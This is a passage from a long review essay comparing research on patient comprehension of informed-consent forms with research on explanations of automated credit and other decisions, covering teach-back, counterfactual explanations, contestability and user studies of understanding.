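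Even when researchers did ask readers, they often asked how well they felt they had understood. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of participants said that GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial consent forms had improved their understanding. The summaries contained errors where the model had gone beyond the source text. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* reports that professionals have generally been more critical of simplified forms than non-medical users. This may be because a reader who hasn't seen the original can't easily spot such errors.

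Dababneh and colleagues included a few randomised trials (three according to their text, four according to their table), but these tested AI systems that helped to inform patients, not rewritten forms. In one, patients informed with the help of AI understood the risks of a procedure significantly better than patients whose consent discussion a physician led. In another, about vasectomy, the reported gain was in clinicians' impression of how well patients understood, which averaged 8.8 with the system and 6.7 without it.

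A study at the University of California, Los Angeles, is designed to fill part of this gap. Clinical Trials Finder's *ACCESS* lists a January 2026 start date and a planned enrolment of 230. The researchers will use comprehension quizzes as well as readability scores to compare original forms with simplified ones, according to FindaTrial's *Using AI to simplify informed consent forms*. The participants will include patients aged 60 and over, but also research staff and review board members, who already know how to read a consent form.

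### Video, conversation and quizzes

Researchers have also changed how patients receive the information. *Study needed on consent process* reports the results of a 2004 review by Flory and Emanuel. Nishimura and colleagues later updated that review, keeping only randomised trials. Both reviews cover consent to research, while the last column of the table covers consent to operations and other medical procedures. Each entry shows how many interventions produced a statistically significant improvement.

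| Aid | Research consent, 2004 review | Research consent, 2013 review | Procedures, trials of 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written material | 6 of 15 | 9 of 22 | 6 of 14 |
| Video and other multimedia | 3 of 12 | 5 of 16 | 15 of 27 |
| Interactive programs | Counted as multimedia | Counted as multimedia | 11 of 13 |
| Longer conversation | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 | No separate count |
| Test with feedback, or teach-back | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

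The first two columns share many trials, so they aren't independent evidence. Counting successes also doesn't show how large the effects were, and a small trial can miss a real improvement. Subject to those limits, aids that make patients do something have raised understanding more often than aids they only read or watch. In the procedure trials, all 8 interactive aids that tested patients and corrected them raised understanding, as did 7 of 9 other interactive aids and 23 of 43 non-interactive ones.

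Trials of video have had mixed results. In a French trial with 843 patients awaiting a heart scan, a five-minute animation raised the average score from 9.5 to 11.8 out of 16. In an American trial, cataract patients who watched a four-minute video scored 79.4%, and those who didn't scored 79.3%. Nishimura and colleagues put the average effect of multimedia in research consent at 0.30, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.84, so they could not rule out that multimedia has no effect.

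The people who most need help may also gain the least from it. Nishimura and colleagues describe a trial in which a specially made video helped university students more than it helped veterans or people with schizophrenia.

Conversation has worked better on average, but not in every trial. In a trial with 230 cancer patients, those who also had a telephone call with an oncology nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for the others. Patients with HIV scored little better after an additional talk with the enrolling doctor, averaging 63% compared with 60% without it. Nishimura and colleagues give the pooled effect of longer discussion as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in their results. Both are significant, but the discrepancy makes it unwise to rely on either number.

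The results for written aids in the procedure trials also suggest that talking helps. Understanding rose in 6 of 10 comparisons when doctors gave patients written material in addition to the usual consent discussion, but in none of the 4 where the material replaced part of the usual process.

This research is of poor quality. None of the 52 procedure trials had a low risk of bias, and four in five used an unvalidated comprehension test. Weak designs are still appearing. *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* has "randomized" in its subtitle, but the researchers showed the video to everyone who had surgery between April and August 2023 and compared them with patients from October 2023 onwards. Anything else that changed at the hospital in the meantime could account for a difference.

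### Teach-back

*Teach-back* means asking people to restate information in their own words, correcting their errors and asking again. It makes a restatement test part of the explanation. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, tried it in a role-played consent discussion about gallbladder removal. In the ordinary version, the surgeon asks what questions the patient has, answers them and asks for consent. In their scripted teach-back version, the surgeon asks the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives, corrects specific mistakes, then checks again. The surgeon presents this as a check on the surgeon's own explanation, so that the patient doesn't feel examined.

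*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports the largest of the three trials in the table's last row. The 575 patients, at seven American veterans' hospitals, were waiting to have a neck artery cleared, a gallbladder or prostate removed, or a hip replaced. All of them went through the hospitals' computer-based consent program. For a randomly chosen group, the program also prompted the clinician, just before the patient signed, to have the patient recount the key information. The clinician could then explain again anything the patient had got wrong.

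Immediately afterwards, patients answered a questionnaire of 23 to 26 items about their own operation. The teach-back group averaged 71.4% and the others 68.2%. The difference was statistically significant, but it was less than one more correct answer per patient. The effect was largest for the artery operation, where the teach-back group averaged 73.4% and the others 67.7%. Teach-back added 2.6 minutes to each consent discussion, and clinicians were neutral or slightly favourable towards it. Everyone involved knew which patients had received it, and this could have influenced the results in either direction.

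In a smaller, stricter trial of 99 patients having spinal injections, the teach-back group had to repeat 12 key points without error before the physician would accept their consent. They averaged 7.4 out of 10 on a later test, compared with 5.5 after ordinary consent. But a third group, who only looked at diagrams of the 12 points, averaged 7.3. If that result holds up, much of the benefit may come from going over the main points a second time, whatever the method.

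The third trial produced the biggest gain. Finnish patients awaiting spinal surgery took a knowledge test, received it back with corrections and discussed it with a nurse by telephone. They averaged 21.6 out of 27 on admission to hospital, compared with 15.4 for patients who had only routine preparation. The three trials added between 2.3 and 21 minutes of staff time per patient, which may be one reason teach-back is uncommon in practice. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of hospital residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

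### Learning the answers to the test

Flory and Emanuel's review found that test-with-feedback improved scores in all five trials, but they did not accept that the gains showed real understanding. In every trial, the researchers had coached participants on the exact questions they later used to measure understanding. Any improvement, Flory and Emanuel wrote, "would reflect rote memorization of the answers to questions". A patient could learn to tick "true" beside "I may leave at any time" without having thought about leaving.

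Feedback does at least seem to improve recall more than testing alone. In *Testing with feedback improves recall of information in informed consent*, Roberts, Revenson and colleagues showed 120 undergraduates a 20-minute consent video. Students who answered questions during the video and learned whether they were right recalled more than those who answered without feedback and those who got no questions. But better recall doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't show that the students could use the information.

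This objection applies less to teach-back because patients have to use their own words, but much depends on what the clinician asks. The woman in the personality-disorder trial would not have revealed her mistake by defining "random", but she would have by explaining how the researchers would choose her own treatment. The clinician could then have corrected her before she signed. The average scores in these trials don't show whether teach-back improved this kind of appreciation.

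Several trials did measure retention, with conflicting results. In a 1983 experiment, older volunteers who repeated a quiz until they got it right, up to three times, scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. Nishimura and colleagues found no significant benefit for retention in that trial, although another test-with-feedback trial found one. The Finnish spinal patients kept almost all of their advantage for six months, scoring 20.3 compared with 14.6. They had already taken a test and had their answers corrected, so they may have remembered the answers for those six months.

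The advantage from other aids shrank or disappeared over time. Kidney-transplant candidates used a tablet program that made them answer correctly before moving on. On a 31-question test, they answered nearly 7 more questions correctly than the comparison group immediately afterwards, but only about 3 more later. Women who watched a video about hysterectomy did better than the comparison group on the day of the operation, but six weeks after consent both groups had returned to their starting levels.

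There is much less evidence about decisions. In the veterans' hospital trial, ratings of decision quality were similar with and without teach-back. Emanuel and colleagues' medium form raised understanding by almost 14 points over the long form, but readers of the three forms did not differ significantly in how likely they said they were to join the study. Nishimura and colleagues found that these aids left enrolment unchanged or increased it, with one exception. In that trial, requiring doctors to tell cancer patients everything about the study raised understanding from 62% to 74% but lowered enrolment, so better-informed patients may sometimes decline to join.

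*Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment* reports an Ethiopian trial that recorded whether participants stayed in a study, as well as how much they understood. Researchers adapted the consent process in some communities after a short inquiry into local views of research. In those communities, 43% of participants scored at least 75% on the comprehension test, compared with 4.7% elsewhere, and 85.7% stayed in the study, compared with 70.3%. More may have stayed because they better understood what they had agreed to, or because they trusted researchers who had asked about local views. Participants are free to leave a study at any time, so a lower drop-out rate is not in itself evidence that they decided well.

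## Where the comparison with consent holds, and what an explanation can prove

The research on consent forms is evidence about automated decisions only as far as the two situations are alike. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, a team from computer science, medicine and sociology, argue for the comparison in their position paper *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, but they don't suggest copying the consent process exactly.

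### What the two settings share

Consent forms and explanations of automated decisions are both technical texts that an expert organisation writes for a lay reader who has a lot at stake and can't easily check them. The organisation also has its own interests. Hospitals often write consent forms in legal language to protect themselves if something goes wrong, and a lender has a similar reason to send a letter that satisfies the regulator and gives the applicant little to dispute.

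In both cases, disclosure also tends to count as finished once the reader has the text. Menon and colleagues had all filled out a long consent form at the dentist without reading it, and they expect people to treat explanations of automated decisions the same way. They cite a study in which researchers designed explanation rules alongside AI models and found that poor explanations could easily meet the letter of the rules.

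So a delivered letter is no better evidence of understanding than a signed consent form. Applicants will also probably struggle most with ideas they never meet in ordinary life, such as the baseline in a feature attribution, as trial participants did with randomisation.

### Where they differ

A patient reads a consent form before choosing whether to join a trial, so if she misunderstands it, she may not really have given permission. A refused loan applicant reads the explanation after the decision. She isn't giving permission for anything, and the refusal stands whether or not she understands it. The timing does help her, because the lender only has to describe what happened to one person, while a consent form has to cover whatever might happen to anyone in the trial. She may also read more carefully than a trial participant would. Menon and colleagues give the example of mammograms, where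 a patient whose scan shows a possible lump may ask about false positives, while one with a clear scan may ask nothing.

A patient can also question a clinician, who can see that she is confused and try again. A letter doesn't allow for conversation or teach-back, which were among the more successful aids in the consent trials. The applicant can phone the lender, but the person who answers may know no more than she does. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband got a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. When they asked customer service why, a representative blamed the algorithm.

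The people who write a consent form know what the trial protocol says, and anyone with a copy can check the form against it. A company using an automated system may have no comparable document to check its explanations against. Taylor (2023) points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that some systems work in ways that even their designers don't understand, because their behaviour comes from the interaction of code with complex training data. An applicant could then fully understand a letter explaining a decision and still be misinformed. Ordinary medical diagnosis is a closer match than a trial, because doctors sometimes rely on intuition, and Menon and colleagues note that doctors' explanations can be partly a justification put together afterwards.

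The last difference matters most here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent usually counts as sufficiently informed when a competent person has received full disclosure and understands it. A patient who understands the risks can refuse without having to prove her reasons, but an applicant who understands why a lender refused her still has to persuade the lender, a regulator or a court that the decision was wrong.

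### From consent to a right to explanation

Kim and Routledge think consent and explanation are more closely related than this suggests. They argue that a right to an explanation after a decision follows from informed consent. Someone who lets a company process her data is supposed to know what she is agreeing to, but a company that uses machine learning often can't say in advance which data its system will use or what it will infer from them. Her consent is therefore incomplete, and she can reasonably give it only if the company offers some assurance about how it will behave when something unforeseen happens. They argue that being willing to explain decisions afterwards is uniquely suited to giving that assurance. They compare her to a surgical patient who agrees to have tissue removed but should still be able to veto its later use in research.

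Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom a decision has harmed or wronged can demand to know what happened, since otherwise they can't tell who is responsible or what needs putting right. Everyone else can ask for updates on how the company has used their data, so they can decide whether to keep trusting it. For a credit decision, Kim and Routledge suggest listing the five or ten inputs with the largest impact, which they define as the input's weight multiplied by the applicant's value for it. They rescale the inputs so the average applicant has a value of zero on each. For the invented lender, this gives the same ranking as the comparison with the average applicant, so the missed payment comes first.

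This argument depends heavily on the word "uniquely", but a company could also show that it is accountable by letting outsiders audit its system or by having a person reconsider disputed decisions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue more generally, in *No right to an explanation*, that most versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what their supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor would rather evaluate systems by their outcomes. That could reveal that a lender treats some group badly, but would be unlikely to reveal a clerical error in one person's file.

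Cordasco and Véliz argue that people's interest in speaking up for themselves can't support a general right to explanation, because requiring explanations that are both true and checkable would make some kinds of decision less accurate. But they allow that trust, fairness or legality can justify a detailed explanation in particular cases. In medical ethics, *Trust but verify* argues that social trust alone can't justify consent requirements, since patients have good reason to be sceptical of health care systems. This objection is less of a problem for Kim and Routledge, because they want companies to give people evidence for deciding whether to trust them.

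Kim and Routledge concede a more serious limit, which is that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where a company doesn't need consent. The GDPR allows some automated decisions because a contract requires them, and an argument from consent does little for the people those decisions affect. In CK's case, the Court of Justice reasoned instead that people need explanations to contest decisions.

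### A possible counterpart of the therapeutic misconception

Many trial participants believed that someone had chosen their treatment to suit their personal needs. Refused applicants might make a similar mistake and believe that the system had weighed their personal circumstances, though this is only a hypothesis. Suppose an applicant missed a payment because she was in hospital. She reads that "a missed payment" counted against her, and assumes that the lender knew about her hospital stay and held the payment against her anyway. In fact, none of the system's three inputs records why anyone missed a payment.

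If applicants do think this way, that belief could stop them from contesting the decision. Someone who believes that the lender has already considered her illness has no reason to mention it. The nearest thing to evidence is an example that Menon and colleagues take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which judges who use an automated prediction assume that it accounts for the severity of the crime when it doesn't. But judges use the prediction as professionals, while applicants are the subject of the decision. Applicants might just as easily assume that a computer never considers anyone's circumstances. A researcher could find out by asking refused applicants what they think the lender knew about them, which a test of recall or restatement wouldn't cover.

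### A refusal based on a wrong record

Recourse and contesting a decision require different information. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as cooperative, because the applicant accepts the refusal, and contesting as adversarial, because the lender may prefer that she never finds the mistake.

If the missed payment on the applicant's file at the invented lender is a clerical error, she should have scored 40 instead of 10.

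The lender could tell her that it would have approved her if she had earned 5,000 more. This is true of its system, and nearly anyone could understand it. She might spend a year getting a pay rise and then borrow with a score of exactly 20, the lowest the lender accepts, believing that the first refusal had been fair. The error would still be on her file, lowering her score by 30 points on every application.

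If the lender sends her a ranked list of reasons instead, the missed payment comes first, and she can see straight away that something is wrong. If the lender ranks the reasons by comparing her with a comfortably approved customer, income comes first, but the missed payment is still second. The list is less reliable with a bigger model. A small error can change the decision in a borderline case, and if the model has hundreds of inputs, the incorrect one may not be among the four reasons an American lender typically gives.

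A comprehension test wouldn't show the difference between these letters. A reader could restate the income letter perfectly and apply it correctly to her own finances without suspecting an error.

Counterfactuals can expose errors when they happen to mention the incorrect input. If the lender had recorded her income as 40,000 when it was 50,000, the statement "45,000 would have been enough" would reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers is already lower. But such errors are more or less random, so nobody can be sure that the bank will send the counterfactual that reveals the error.

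Methods designed for recourse make this worse. They often leave out anything the applicant can't change, such as her age, because she couldn't act on the advice. She can't change a past missed payment either, so a method that follows this rule would skip "if you had not missed a payment", the only single-input counterfactual that would have exposed the error. For the same reason, Huang and Grote doubt that one counterfactual can serve both purposes. The inputs that matter most for a discrimination complaint, such as race or age, are usually ones nobody can change at will.

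### When a decision counts as wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what an applicant would have to show before a lender ought to reverse its decision. They judge the decision by the lender's own standards, on the grounds that most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. They call a decision *normatively correct* if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't, because the lender wants to lend to people who will repay. "Normative" here refers only to the lender's aims, which may not be morally good.

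The lender can't see the future, so it accepts some risk. It picks a threshold τ and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above it. Write p(x) for the true share of people with characteristics x who repay. A decision is *epistemically correct*, meaning correct given the available information, if it approves exactly when

p(x) > τ

In practice the lender doesn't know p and can't be certain of x. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the characteristics on file, x̃, and it approves when p̂(x̃) > τ. The decision can therefore go wrong because the model is wrong, the file is wrong, or both.

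Suppose 95% of people with the applicant's true record repay, and the lender's threshold is 90%. Refusing her is then epistemically incorrect, but if she would have lost her job the following month and defaulted, the refusal is normatively correct by luck.

### Why an odd explanation proves so little

An applicant might try to show that a decision was wrong by pointing out that its explanation makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds of explanation that might be challenged this way, and pair each with a rule of thumb it might violate. A counterfactual might violate the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. An explanation from LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a straight-line approximation to the model around one person's case, might violate the rule that an improvement, such as a higher income, shouldn't make the result worse. An anchor,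 which is a set of conditions that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar cases, might conflict with a belief that certain facts are enough to justify the opposite decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a clash of this kind means there is an error somewhere near the person's case. They also use an example to show that the decision in her own case may still be correct. The model in the example has a single input, x, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repaying is x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

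An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the lender refuses her. Her counterfactual is that at 0.26 the estimate would have been 0.52, and the lender would have approved her. (The paper uses 0.25, but under its own model the lender would still refuse her at that value. Any slightly higher value works.) She could fairly complain that two nearly identical people got different decisions. The error she has found is the other person's approval, because their true chances of repaying are 20% and 26% and the lender should have refused both.

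The LIME example concerns someone at 0.6, whom the model approves with an estimate of 0.8. The explanation has a slope of −2, so better applicants get lower estimates, which is absurd. The estimates are wrong (at 0.55 the model gives 90% when the truth is 55%), but everyone within 0.1 of this person should get the loan. In the Anchors example, someone at 0.55 learns that the model approves everybody between 0.25 and 0.75. This conflicts with the correct belief that nobody below 0.5 should be approved. The model does wrongly approve people at 0.49, but its decision at 0.55 is right. The people in these two examples were approved and have nothing to contest, but swapping approval and refusal gives matching examples in which people are refused.

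Freiesleben and colleagues also found a clash in real data, 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would find it strange that asking for more money helped. The model, a deliberately overfitted decision tree, was 68% accurate. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

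So this applicant would have had good reason to be suspicious, even though the oddity didn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a clash a very weak signal, because most models make mistakes somewhere. That seems right for a single oddity in a generally accurate model, but in a model as bad as this one, a strange explanation would be a reasonable ground for reviewing the case.

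### Evidence that justifies reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that the lender's data are wrong. If the applicant can prove that she never missed a payment, and the lender's model approves her once the record is corrected, the lender can refuse only by doubting the model it relies on. To win this argument, she needs to see her file and have something like bank statements that prove it wrong, but she doesn't need to understand the model.

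Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Arbitrary choices in training can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse her. Either 30 or 70 of them are wrong about her, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random from the group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the share of models that give the less common decision.

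This shows that the decision depended partly on arbitrary choices, but it is weaker evidence for reversal than it may look. The 30% is the chance that a randomly picked model is wrong about her, not the chance that this refusal was wrong, and most of the models also produce a refusal. The result also assumes that the data are correct. If the file wrongly includes a missed payment, all 100 models will use the same false entry and may all refuse someone who should have the loan.

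The remaining kind is evidence the system never used. A student accused of cheating can show her professor earlier drafts, and an applicant could show a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor makes no more mistakes on average with extra information than without it. They consider such evidence the closest anyone can usually get to showing that a decision was normatively incorrect, since nobody can know in advance whether a loan will be repaid.

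In practice the lender won't have a model that can take the new evidence into account, so the applicant has to argue for its importance and negotiate with the lender. The proof also covers only predictors that have the extra information about everyone, whereas applicants will tend to send in only what helps them, which gives a lender some reason to discount it.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view, for example, could include submitting new facts. They also say that companies shouldn't be able to meet their obligations with standard explanations alone. The Court of Justice was more lenient, suggesting that it might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result. The lender's income letter does that, but it would leave the applicant unaware of the error. Her separate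 right under Article 15 to see the data would help her more.

### Enough for a review

Other scholars have been more optimistic. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose 2017 paper made counterfactual explanations popular, wrote that these can offer "valuable information for data subjects to exercise their right to contest" (quoted in Huang and Grote). Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations help people challenge decisions when people combine them with their own intuitions. In Freiesleben and colleagues' account of this idea, an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances can see that something is wrong with the model, and has grounds to object.

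Part of the disagreement is about how much an objection has to achieve. Huang and Grote distinguish between information that is enough to trigger a review and information that is enough to overturn a decision, and they adopt the lower standard. By that standard, a strange explanation can be useful even if the decision turns out to be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues ask about the higher standard, although they accept that an error nearby might be a starting point for a challenge.

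The wrong-record case also supports the optimists. The applicant who reads "missed payment" and objects is relying on her memory of her own payments, not on a rule of thumb about how credit ought to work, so the proofs about rules of thumb don't apply. She can tell from the list of reasons which bank statements to look for, though the list doesn't prove that the lender was wrong.

Discrimination is another exception. Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough by itself to contest a decision. It concerns the applicant's own case, and it can be a ground for complaint even if the employer's prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, so their negative results don't cover them. But the right counterfactual can be hard to find. An employer's system might reject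 a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Ruling out discrimination on ten characteristics, with one alternative for each, would require checking 1,023 combinations.

People may need expert knowledge to see why a useful counterfactual matters. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he weren't a vegan. The pattern is sensible in general, because vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation can help him see that the model didn't account for his thalassaemia, but only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

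### Letting people question the model

Both papers recommend letting people try alternative inputs themselves, a limited number of times. The applicant could enter her true record and see the result change from refusal to approval. Choosing the inputs herself would also protect her from a lender that picked the true counterfactual least likely to cause it trouble.

The limit on the number of questions matters because enough answers can reveal the model. If the invented lender returned a score each time, someone could work out its whole formula with four well-chosen questions. A commercial model would take many more, but businesses have already raised this objection to Colorado's draft rules. Huang and Grote add that answers can expose sensitive information.

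An applicant who can ask only a few questions has to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was rejected because of poor results on personality tests. He knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it had anything to do with the tests. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker who knows the law and the system and can help them choose their questions. This would cost much more than generating a counterfactual, which is popular partly because it is cheap. For simple data errors, they recommend the easier step of having the bank show people its record of them and ask whether it is correct. They go too far in saying that this guarantees any error will come to light, because people also overlook mistakes in forms they filled in themselves.

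## Experiments on whether explanations improve understanding

An applicant who gets a counterfactual, a ranked list of reasons or a chance to question the model has to work out what she can learn from it about the system. Researchers have tested whether people can do this after showing them explanations of automated decisions. Some participants played a refused applicant, while others played a lender or used a system's advice, so the results don't all apply equally well to people affected by such decisions.

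### Single values and ranges

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024). They asked 252 American adults, recruited online, to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, made the decisions from four inputs: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term.

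Some participants saw *point* counterfactuals, which give a single value for each input. The others saw *region* counterfactuals, which give a range for each input and guarantee approval to anyone whose inputs all fall within those ranges. The invented lender's point counterfactual would be an income of 45,000, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 80 per cent. A region could be an income of at least 45,000, no more than one missed payment and a debt ratio of at most 80 per cent.

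Participants answered 12 questions, each with an explanation in front of them. Four questions asked which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved, four asked for a prediction about a new application, and four asked which input of an approved application would most easily lead to refusal if changed. People given region counterfactuals averaged 9.24 correct answers, and people given point counterfactuals, the usual kind, averaged 5.46. Guessing would have earned about 4.3, not far below the point group's average, assuming that the last kind of question offered all four inputs and that predictions counted as correct if they were on the right side of the line between approval and refusal.

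Participants saw the explanation as a table, as sentences or as a chart, and the format made no detectable difference to these scores, although those with charts finished faster (6.0 minutes, compared with 8.2 for sentences). The explanation's content mattered much more than its format, which is discouraging for laws that regulate wording.

Regions have an advantage partly because of how the test is designed. Someone with a region can answer many of the questions by checking whether each number falls inside its range, while someone with a point has to decide how close is close enough. Of the 125 people with points, 45 described making this kind of judgment. Regions also give no information about applications outside them, some of which the invented lender would approve because a higher income makes up for more debt.

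VanNostrand and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results can't show whether a point counterfactual is better than nothing. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 online workers to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, while the others got feature attributions, point counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less.

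For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate, with an explanation if their group received one, and then guessed the true price. Only the group shown ranges came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so Röber and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the "clear superiority" of ranges.

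For the next 20 houses, participants had to guess the AI's prediction before seeing it. No group did significantly better than the one without explanations. This second test comes closer to measuring understanding of the system, because on the first, people could do well just by staying near the AI's estimate. Later in the experiment, the group with ranges did let the AI decide more often, at least when they had full information about the house.

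Some older experiments that VanNostrand and colleagues review had more positive results. In one, by Cheng and colleagues, feature attributions helped people predict a model's university admissions decisions. In another, by Bove and colleagues, people understood a loan model better after seeing several counterfactual points instead of one. Explanations can therefore improve measured understanding, but the improvement depends on the kind of explanation and the test.

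### Giving people control

Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants try out inputs depends on the assumption that people learn more when they can explore. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested a related idea on 64 students of technical subjects in a German laboratory. The students had 30 minutes to work out how five inputs, labelled A to E, affected an outcome, F. The labels had no meaning, so they could not rely on beliefs about how loans or house prices work.

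All the students could pick from ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group had fixed settings. For a second group, the software randomly varied which inputs the counterfactuals tended to change. The third group used sliders to control which inputs tended to change, and could exclude an input.

| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
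| Measured understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings. They found the task harder and more frustrating, felt they understood less, and scored no better on the test. With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of half a point. Scores were also high in every group, which left limited room for improvement. The sliders controlled how the software searched for counterfactuals, which is more abstract than entering one's own income and seeing what happens.

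Other experiments have found benefits from interactive explanations. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who used interactive counterfactuals reported substantially more trust and a stronger sense of understanding than people with static explanations. According to Kölmel and colleagues, Cheng's group found that sliders also improved measured understanding, though people took longer. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that many such gains came from extra information, since people who can manipulate an explanation usually see more of the model. When they gave all their groups equivalent information, the gain disappeared. This distinction may not matter much to an applicant, who benefits from the extra information however she gets it.

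Participants in the 2025 experiment also often equated decisions they found understandable with fair ones. If refused applicants do the same, a clear explanation could discourage some of them from contesting a wrong decision.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as crossbows and tides. After trying to explain how these worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or for procedures, such as baking.

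One proposed cause of this overconfidence is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. People can easily tell whether they know the capital of Peru, but not whether they have fully explained how tides work. Both causes could apply to a refusal letter. An applicant who has read "missed payments, debt ratio, income" can name the parts of the decision but can't tell from the list what is missing.

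Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who read explanations of a loan model. The participants were 40 people from a university mailing list, supervised by video, and 107 online workers with degrees. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. Coloured shading showed how much each feature of a request raised or lowered that prediction. For one request, for example, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 32%.

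The online workers rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points. The average rating was 4.33 after they saw only the predictions and 4.75 after they explored the explanations. It barely changed after they wrote down how the model worked (4.61) and then took a test (4.63). After they saw their test results, it fell to 3.64, lower than before they saw any explanation.

On eight questions about what the model would predict, the online workers averaged only 2.66 correct answers and the supervised group only 2.85, while guessing would have yielded about 1.87. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped.

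The study also reproduces Rozenblit and Keil's finding only in part. In the supervised group, writing an explanation was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. Among the online workers, who spent less time on it, ratings fell significantly only after they learned their scores. Lowering one's rating after a bad test result is a reasonable response to new evidence, so no special illusion is needed to explain the drop. But the high ratings beforehand were still mistaken. An applicant reading a letter at home is in the same position as the online workers before they saw their results, because nobody will test her.

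Users of a system that predicts whether drivers are over the alcohol limit have since shown the same overconfidence. Kölmel and colleagues think the illusion may also explain their own results, because the students with the least control felt they understood the most but did not score significantly better.

VanNostrand and colleagues found a closer match between felt understanding and test scores. People given region counterfactuals felt they understood more and also scored higher on the test. Across all participants, those who felt they understood more tended to score higher. Still, felt understanding and confidence together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores, so people's own ratings are a weak guide to what they know.

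### Explanations with nothing in them

Some explanations raise trust without containing any information. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

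Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to use it to plan meals for their mother. Ten got no explanations, and ten got real ones, for instance that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs. The other ten got *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but explain nothing, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

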